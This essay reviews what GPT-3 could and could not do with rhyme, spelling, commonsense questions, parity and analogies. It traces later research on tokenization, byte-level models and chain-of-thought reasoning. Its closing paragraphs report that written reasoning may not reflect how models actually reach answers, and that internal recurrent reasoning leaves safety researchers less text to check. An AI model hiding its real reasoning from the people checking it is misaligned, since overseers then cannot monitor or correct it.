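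A rival explanation offered in 2020 was that GPT-3 rhymed badly because it wrote from left to right and could not revise. A poet can choose the last word of a line first and write toward it, or go back and change the line before. GPT-3 could not change a token once the software had chosen it, so it might reach the end of a line with no rhyme that made sense. This would explain why phonetic spellings did not help. It does not explain why GPT-3 also failed when users gave it a single word to rhyme or asked it to explain someone else's pun, since neither task requires planning a line.

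### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Later research showed that a model can plan a rhyme even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, they made the model plan for a word they had chosen, and it ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

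Those experiments covered one closed model, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another. Adding that difference at the last word of the first line changed how the next line ended. For example, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

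The words in the middle of the line changed as well as the last one. To check that these middle words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Some were base models, so planning does not require training to follow instructions. These models are much newer than GPT-3, so GPT-3 may still have planned badly or not at all.

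The same experiments count against Gwern's prediction about scale. Models in the same family share a tokenizer, and larger ones generally rhymed more consistently. Spelling gave them little help, because at least half of the rhyming words in the test were single tokens. Even when rhyming words were split, their final tokens often differed. For example, Gemma 2's tokenizer splits "flair" into "fla" and "ir", and "glare" into "g" and "lare". *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 has internal representations of how words sound, which a model that only memorized rhyming pairs would not need.

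Gwern's view had shifted by about June 2024. The review of the page's worst experiments says that scaling can solve rhyme "to some degree", because larger models memorize more pairs, although better tokens would be the best solution. Maar and colleagues used ten common rhyme sounds, so memorization may still explain a good deal of their results. Still, the practical forecast was wrong, because later chatbots still use subword tokens and rhyme so readily that users have trouble getting them to stop.

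### Counting letters in newer models

Spelling has improved more unevenly. A popular joke in 2024 was that chatbots could not count the r's in "strawberry". *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on questions of this kind about strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a given letter correctly 89 percent of the time but found where the letter first occurred only 65 percent of the time.

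Tokens explained less of the models' trouble with letters than Gwern's account would suggest. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with errors in counting letters, while longer words and higher counts were clearly harder. Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position, which was harder when the letter was inside a long token. For GPT-4o, the correlation between token length and accuracy was about -0.25, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation between right and wrong answers. But all seven models use BPE, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done with direct access to letters.

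Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in newer models. In *SyntaxBench*, they asked eight open models how many characters a word contained. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent for English words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100 percent to 75 percent. Part of the decline must be due to length, since words with more tokens tend to have more letters to count.

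Random strings of letters help separate the two effects. The researchers matched them to the English words in length, but tokenizers split them into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. Across all the tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, though they should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the problem. Another 172 comparisons had no significant difference, so the effect is real but doesn't appear in most comparisons.

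Larger models did better here too. With four worked examples, accuracy on the counting task rose from 70 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 96 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. In a harder task, models had to return the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best score was 6.75 percent. None of the models tested had more than about 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 may do much better.

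Giving a model the letters in a word also does not ensure that it can use them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that built each token's spelling into the numbers representing it. The modified model counted three r's in "strawberry", while the ordinary model counted two, and it was better at locating letters. It still could not reverse a word. For example, when asked to reverse "wheat", it wrote "wheat" instead of "taehw".

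### Models that read bytes

The most direct test of Gwern's theory is to train a model without BPE. Byte-level models receive text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, and an ordinary English letter is one byte. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models of several sizes on approximately the same amount of text. They then tested them on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word manipulation:

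| Parameters | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The smallest byte model made far fewer mistakes than a subword model 15 times its size, which supports Gwern's view on spelling. The subword models improved slowly with scale, as Gwern had expected. These results are weaker evidence about rhyme, because rhyme also depends on sound.

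Byte models need more computation, however, because a subword token typically covers about four bytes, so a byte model has to process about four times as many positions for the same text. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

Other designs, including H-Net and Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, try to avoid this problem by grouping the bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. After the question "Who composed *The Magic Flute*?", for example, the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the remaining letters are easy. A large network processes the groups, and two small ones convert bytes into groups and back. The design matched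 Llama 3 at sizes up to 8 billion parameters for the same training computation, and it did better on tests of spelling and phonology.

Gwern had called the need to move away from BPE "increasingly urgent" and expected longer context windows to make character-level models practical. Windows have since grown much longer, but leading models still rely almost exclusively on subword methods, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), which notes that byte models have had difficulty matching their training efficiency. Switching may also bring little gain on general benchmarks. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), a byte model did much better than subword models on CUTE, but neither type was clearly ahead on the other benchmarks.

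Gwern also suggested less demanding remedies, such as adding phonetic transcriptions to the training data, or splitting the same word in different ways during training so that the model learns that the versions are equivalent. Gwern guessed that writing 1 percent or less of the training text as separate characters might also be enough.

*Bolmo* (2025) comes close to testing that last idea. It converted Olmo 3, an open subword model, into a byte model and trained it further on data that included spelling exercises, about 0.04 percent of the total. For comparison, the original subword model got the same extra training. The subword model's score on CUTE rose from 56.9 to 72.9, while the byte version reached 78.6, so most of the improvement came without changing the tokens. *Bolmo* also found that a short period of training on bytes was not enough to teach the byte version spelling without the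 exercises.

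## How well did GPT-3 handle common sense, logic and analogy?

GPT-3's trouble with spelling and rhyme was unusual because it came from the model's text encoding, which hid the letters inside words. Questions about everyday life, such as whether people should drink bleach, were a fairer test of what the model had learned, because answering them didn't depend on seeing those letters.

In early 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, listed simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many cookies are on two plates with one cookie each. Gwern and others put these questions to GPT-3, which answered many of them correctly. According to a wiki page called *GPT-3*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, counted five to seven right answers out of nine, depending on how strict the grading was.

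Another early user asked GPT-3 the questions in the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, where it played Stephen Hawking, and reported that it handled them all well. In the transcript, though, "Hawking" answers that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three, so it could produce the right answer but not reliably when asked.

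### The 157 tests

Marcus then wrote harder questions with Ernest Davis. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them in August 2020. Each test gave GPT-3 the opening of a short story to continue. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

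In the best-known example, you pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a bad cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to take grape juice for a poison. Gwern advises leaving irrelevant details out of prompts because readers expect every detail in human writing to matter. This suggests another explanation for the continuation, since a character in a story who tries and fails to smell a drink is usually about to be poisoned.

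That defense also makes some of GPT-3's successes less convincing. When the added ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in the hospital, and Marcus and Davis gave it credit each time. If it was only continuing a poisoning story, those answers are poor evidence that it had learned that bleach is dangerous.

The overall score means very little because of how Marcus and Davis chose the questions. They designed them to be hard, tested them on AI Dungeon, and dropped an unrecorded number that it answered sensibly. The list also includes near-duplicates, which are questions they had rerun after fixing typing errors. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and strongly discouraged using the set to measure progress.

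Gwern objected to the use of AI Dungeon because its developers had changed the model and the prompts to produce entertaining adventures, and because the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that AI Dungeon had failed, it solved about half. This is a good reason not to treat AI Dungeon's mistakes as GPT-3's, but the 70 published failures did come from GPT-3. The retest left out the questions that AI Dungeon had answered correctly, so GPT-3 would probably have scored higher on the full set.

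### The 2022 rerun

In 2022 Alexander tried six of the published failures on the then-current version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures could show improvement but never deterioration. For example, GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs on a log in 2020, but in 2022 it counted five.

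Their objection is stronger than it may look. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each question right and never improves. If someone retests it on six questions it failed earlier, it will get at least four right about a third of the time.

Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, now 80 questions, on text-davinci-002, which had 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They acknowledged that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better, but on strict grading it improved only slightly, from 45 to 50 percent. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

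The comparison has another problem. In 2020 Summers-Stay ran nearly every question twice, once at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness, and once at 0.7. The 2022 rerun used only 0.7. Separating the settings changes the result considerably, at least for the 21 scenarios near the start of both lists that have results for all three runs:

| Run | Temperature | Successes out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
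| 2020 | 0 | 14 |
| 2020 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0.7 | 8 |

At the same temperature, the newer model did much better than the old one. But the old model did better still at temperature 0, which supports Gwern's claim that random sampling made GPT-3 look less capable than it was.

These scenarios are only about a quarter of the set, and grading them was a matter of judgment. In one, the narrator stirs lemonade with a paper napkin. In 2020 Marcus and Davis accepted a continuation in which the napkin disintegrates and the narrator has to use "my fingers to get the sugar off my hands". In 2022 they failed one in which the napkin falls apart and gets all over the narrator's shirt.

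Some critics suspected that OpenAI was fixing known mistakes by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relayed the economist Gary Smith's claim that the company got humanlike responses by hiring humans to write them. OpenAI had publicly described employing about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. It used both to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. This kind of training changes how a model answers in general, without anyone having to write replies to users.

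The contractors could still have patched some famous failures. But text-davinci-002 still failed 40 percent of Marcus and Davis's questions almost two years after they became public, so any patching was not very thorough. A wrong answer that becomes right the next day is also weak evidence of patching, since random sampling alone can cause the change.

Alexander argued more broadly that critics could always find new failures, even while models were improving quickly. He imagined a benchmark of every reasoning problem one might ask a person, on which GPT-2 scores 20 percent and GPT-3 scores 40 percent. Despite that improvement, a critic could still fill an article with GPT-3's mistakes. Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to get any given example right, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but thought they still lacked an internal model of the world. Both sides expected many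 successes and many failures, so a list of them cannot settle the disagreement.

### Parity and the number of steps

The parity task from Gwern's experiments is a cleaner test because a wrong answer can't be justified as part of a story. The model has to output 1 if the input has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. A person can solve this by starting at "even", reading from left to right, and switching between even and odd at each 1. For 1101, this gives odd, even, even, odd, so the answer is 1.

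People make mistakes on this test too. The LessWrong user who proposed it asked for an output of 1 when the number of ones was even, but gave examples that followed the opposite rule.

GPT-3 split its probability evenly between the two answers. The text encoding cannot explain this, because Gwern had put spaces between the digits. When GPT-3 wrote an answer, it mostly copied the previous line.

Gwern suspected that GPT-3 did not have enough steps to compute the answer. It produces each token in one forward pass, which runs the text through a fixed stack of 96 layers. If the answer has to come immediately after the question, the model has to do all the work in that single pass. If a problem has too many steps that depend on one another, the model cannot complete them all in one pass, even if it can do each step separately.

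Later theory supports the general idea but makes parity a doubtful example of it. A fixed number of layers can in principle compute parity for a string of any length, because the network can count all the ones at once and then check whether the total is odd. Learning to do so is difficult. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that changing one digit has less influence on a transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, as the string gets longer, yet every such change has to reverse the answer for parity.

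Keeping track of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them is a better example of a serial problem. Theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can do this for arbitrarily many swaps. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers become much more powerful when they can write intermediate steps. The model runs another forward pass for each new token and can use what it has already written as memory. For parity, it would write the running result, such as "odd, even, even, odd", before answering.

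Written steps help only if most of them are correct. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern gives the example of a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves about 60 percent of such problems, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time solves 95 percent. In parity, two mistakes cancel out, so the chance of a correct answer after n steps is (1 + (2p − 1)^n)/2, where p is the chance of getting one step right. For 20 digits, that chance is 51 percent at 90 percent accuracy per step, hardly better than a coin toss, and 83 percent at 99 percent accuracy.

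Other users got GPT-3 closer to solving parity by having it work through pairs of digits or by explaining how to count the ones. It could follow the procedure but kept making small mistakes.

### From AI Dungeon to reasoning models

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon and users of OpenAI's service discovered that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step that it could not do all at once. By Gwern's account, it failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if the user set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the steps. In one case the character was Holo, a wolf girl from an anime.

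Gwern's fiction page now recommends writing problems as a multi-step process or "inner monologue". The observation behind this advice dates from 2020, but that phrase was probably added later, since an early copy of the advice lacks it and the current passage cites research from 2021.

These early successes often needed a lot of human help. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* describes an attempt to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers in AI Dungeon. The user ran two copies of the model, one to take the next number off the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked on small sums but had trouble with large ones. During the dialogue, GPT-3 suggested splitting the list into three parts, and the user had to steer it away from that. Another user tried the same opening and got nothing useful. One commenter warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be the ones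 where the human's share of the work was hardest to see.

A simpler method was to ask for a reason before a verdict. The prompt in *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* lists products, each followed by a reason it would or wouldn't suit a startup and then a yes or no. For a set of legal compliance tools, GPT-3 wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, then gave "No" a probability of 88 percent. GPT-3 may have copied this reason, because one of the examples in the prompt rejected another legal product for nearly the same one.

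In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the idea "chain-of-thought prompting" and tested it systematically. They gave PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, eight example problems with written solutions, and its score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 18 to 57 percent. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on another set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. The phrase did not help with common-sense questions, as one would expect if those questions are hard because they require knowing facts rather than combining many steps.

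Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that this paper came 19 months after the one announcing GPT-3, so outsiders had been able to use a model for well over a year before researchers measured what it could do. Matuschak takes this as a sign that developers may be unable to evaluate a model reliably before releasing it. Hobbyists had found the trick within weeks, so academic researchers could have noticed it sooner. But OpenAI had missed it in its own paper, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests before release.

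For a while, users had to plan the reasoning steps themselves. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, based on the board game Clue, the user instructs the model in the prompt to decide whether each clue is relevant, combine the relevant ones, and then answer.

Developers gradually moved this work into training. According to Gwern, training on written-out reasoning was already standard in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. During training, these models attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. With enough training, the model writes out its steps, checks them and tries another approach without being told to.

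Gwern observed that step-by-step prompting seemed to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters, because smaller ones made too many mistakes along the way. Much smaller models can now reason in writing after training on examples from larger ones, so the limit applied only to prompting.

### Letter-string analogies

If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", replacing the last letter with the one after it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, developed a program called Copycat with Douglas Hofstadter in the 1980s to solve such problems. In 2020 she tried them on GPT-3 and found impressive answers mixed with mistakes no person would make.

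Gwern found that GPT-3 failed one of these problems in ordinary text but solved it with spaces between the letters, though spacing did not fix every analogy. The fiction page prints the first half of the problem as "abc : abcd", almost certainly a slip for "abc : abd", because the page gives the answer for "ijk" as "ijl", not "ijkl".

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu made the much stronger claim in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as college students, or better, in most conditions of their tests. The tests used letter strings, puzzles made of grids of digits, and analogies between words and between stories. GPT-3 had to write its own answers to the letter-string and grid problems, so it could hardly have succeeded by guessing. But their main results came from text-davinci-003, which had much more training than the GPT-3 that Gwern used.

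Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the model's performance depended on how often the ordinary alphabet appeared in its training data, so they wrote new problems using reordered alphabets. Suppose "k" and "p" trade places, so that "p" comes after "j". If "abc" changes to "abd", then "hij" should change to "hip", but a model that sticks to the usual alphabet will answer "hik". People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. The models could usually give the next letter in the new alphabet when asked directly, so they had not simply ignored the new order.

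Webb and colleagues replied that these problems also require keeping an exact count of positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models are bad at for reasons unrelated to analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them about as well as people did without a program. This shows that GPT-4 could identify the rule, because it had to know the rule to write a program that applied it. It doesn't show the same for GPT-3, which had no such tool.

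Two papers from 2025 support the skeptics on narrower grounds. Lewis and Mitchell found that models' answers to story analogies could change with the order of the options, while people's did not. On the harder letter-string problems, both people and models did badly, so the gap between them shrank. Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave letter-string problems to adults, children of about seven to nine, and several language models. The children could apply what they had learned to the Greek alphabet and to a list of symbols, but the models mostly could not. Both papers tested models that answered without a long chain of thought, so they provide little evidence about newer reasoning models.

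### Reasoning in late 2026

Leading models can now carry out long chains of dependent steps in mathematics and programming, and the puzzles that divided Marcus and Gwern no longer test them much. The debate is now about whether the models reason anything like people do. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell argued that they do not, and called for better ways to measure their abilities.

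One reason for doubt is that the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produce its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed half of the written steps and the model did almost as well. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group has asked colleagues to stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". But if a chain of thought repeats itself, half of it can be removed without losing anything the model needs. The theory of serial computation requires only that a model store some intermediate results, so the text doesn't have to be a faithful or efficient explanation.

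Developers are also finding ways for models to take more reasoning steps without writing more text. OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", according to news reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A network with recurrent depth can run the text through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Gwern had speculated that GPT-3 needed to reason in writing because it had no internal memory to reason in. Recurrent depth supplies some of that memory, and safety researchers dislike it because reasoning done internally leaves them less text to check.
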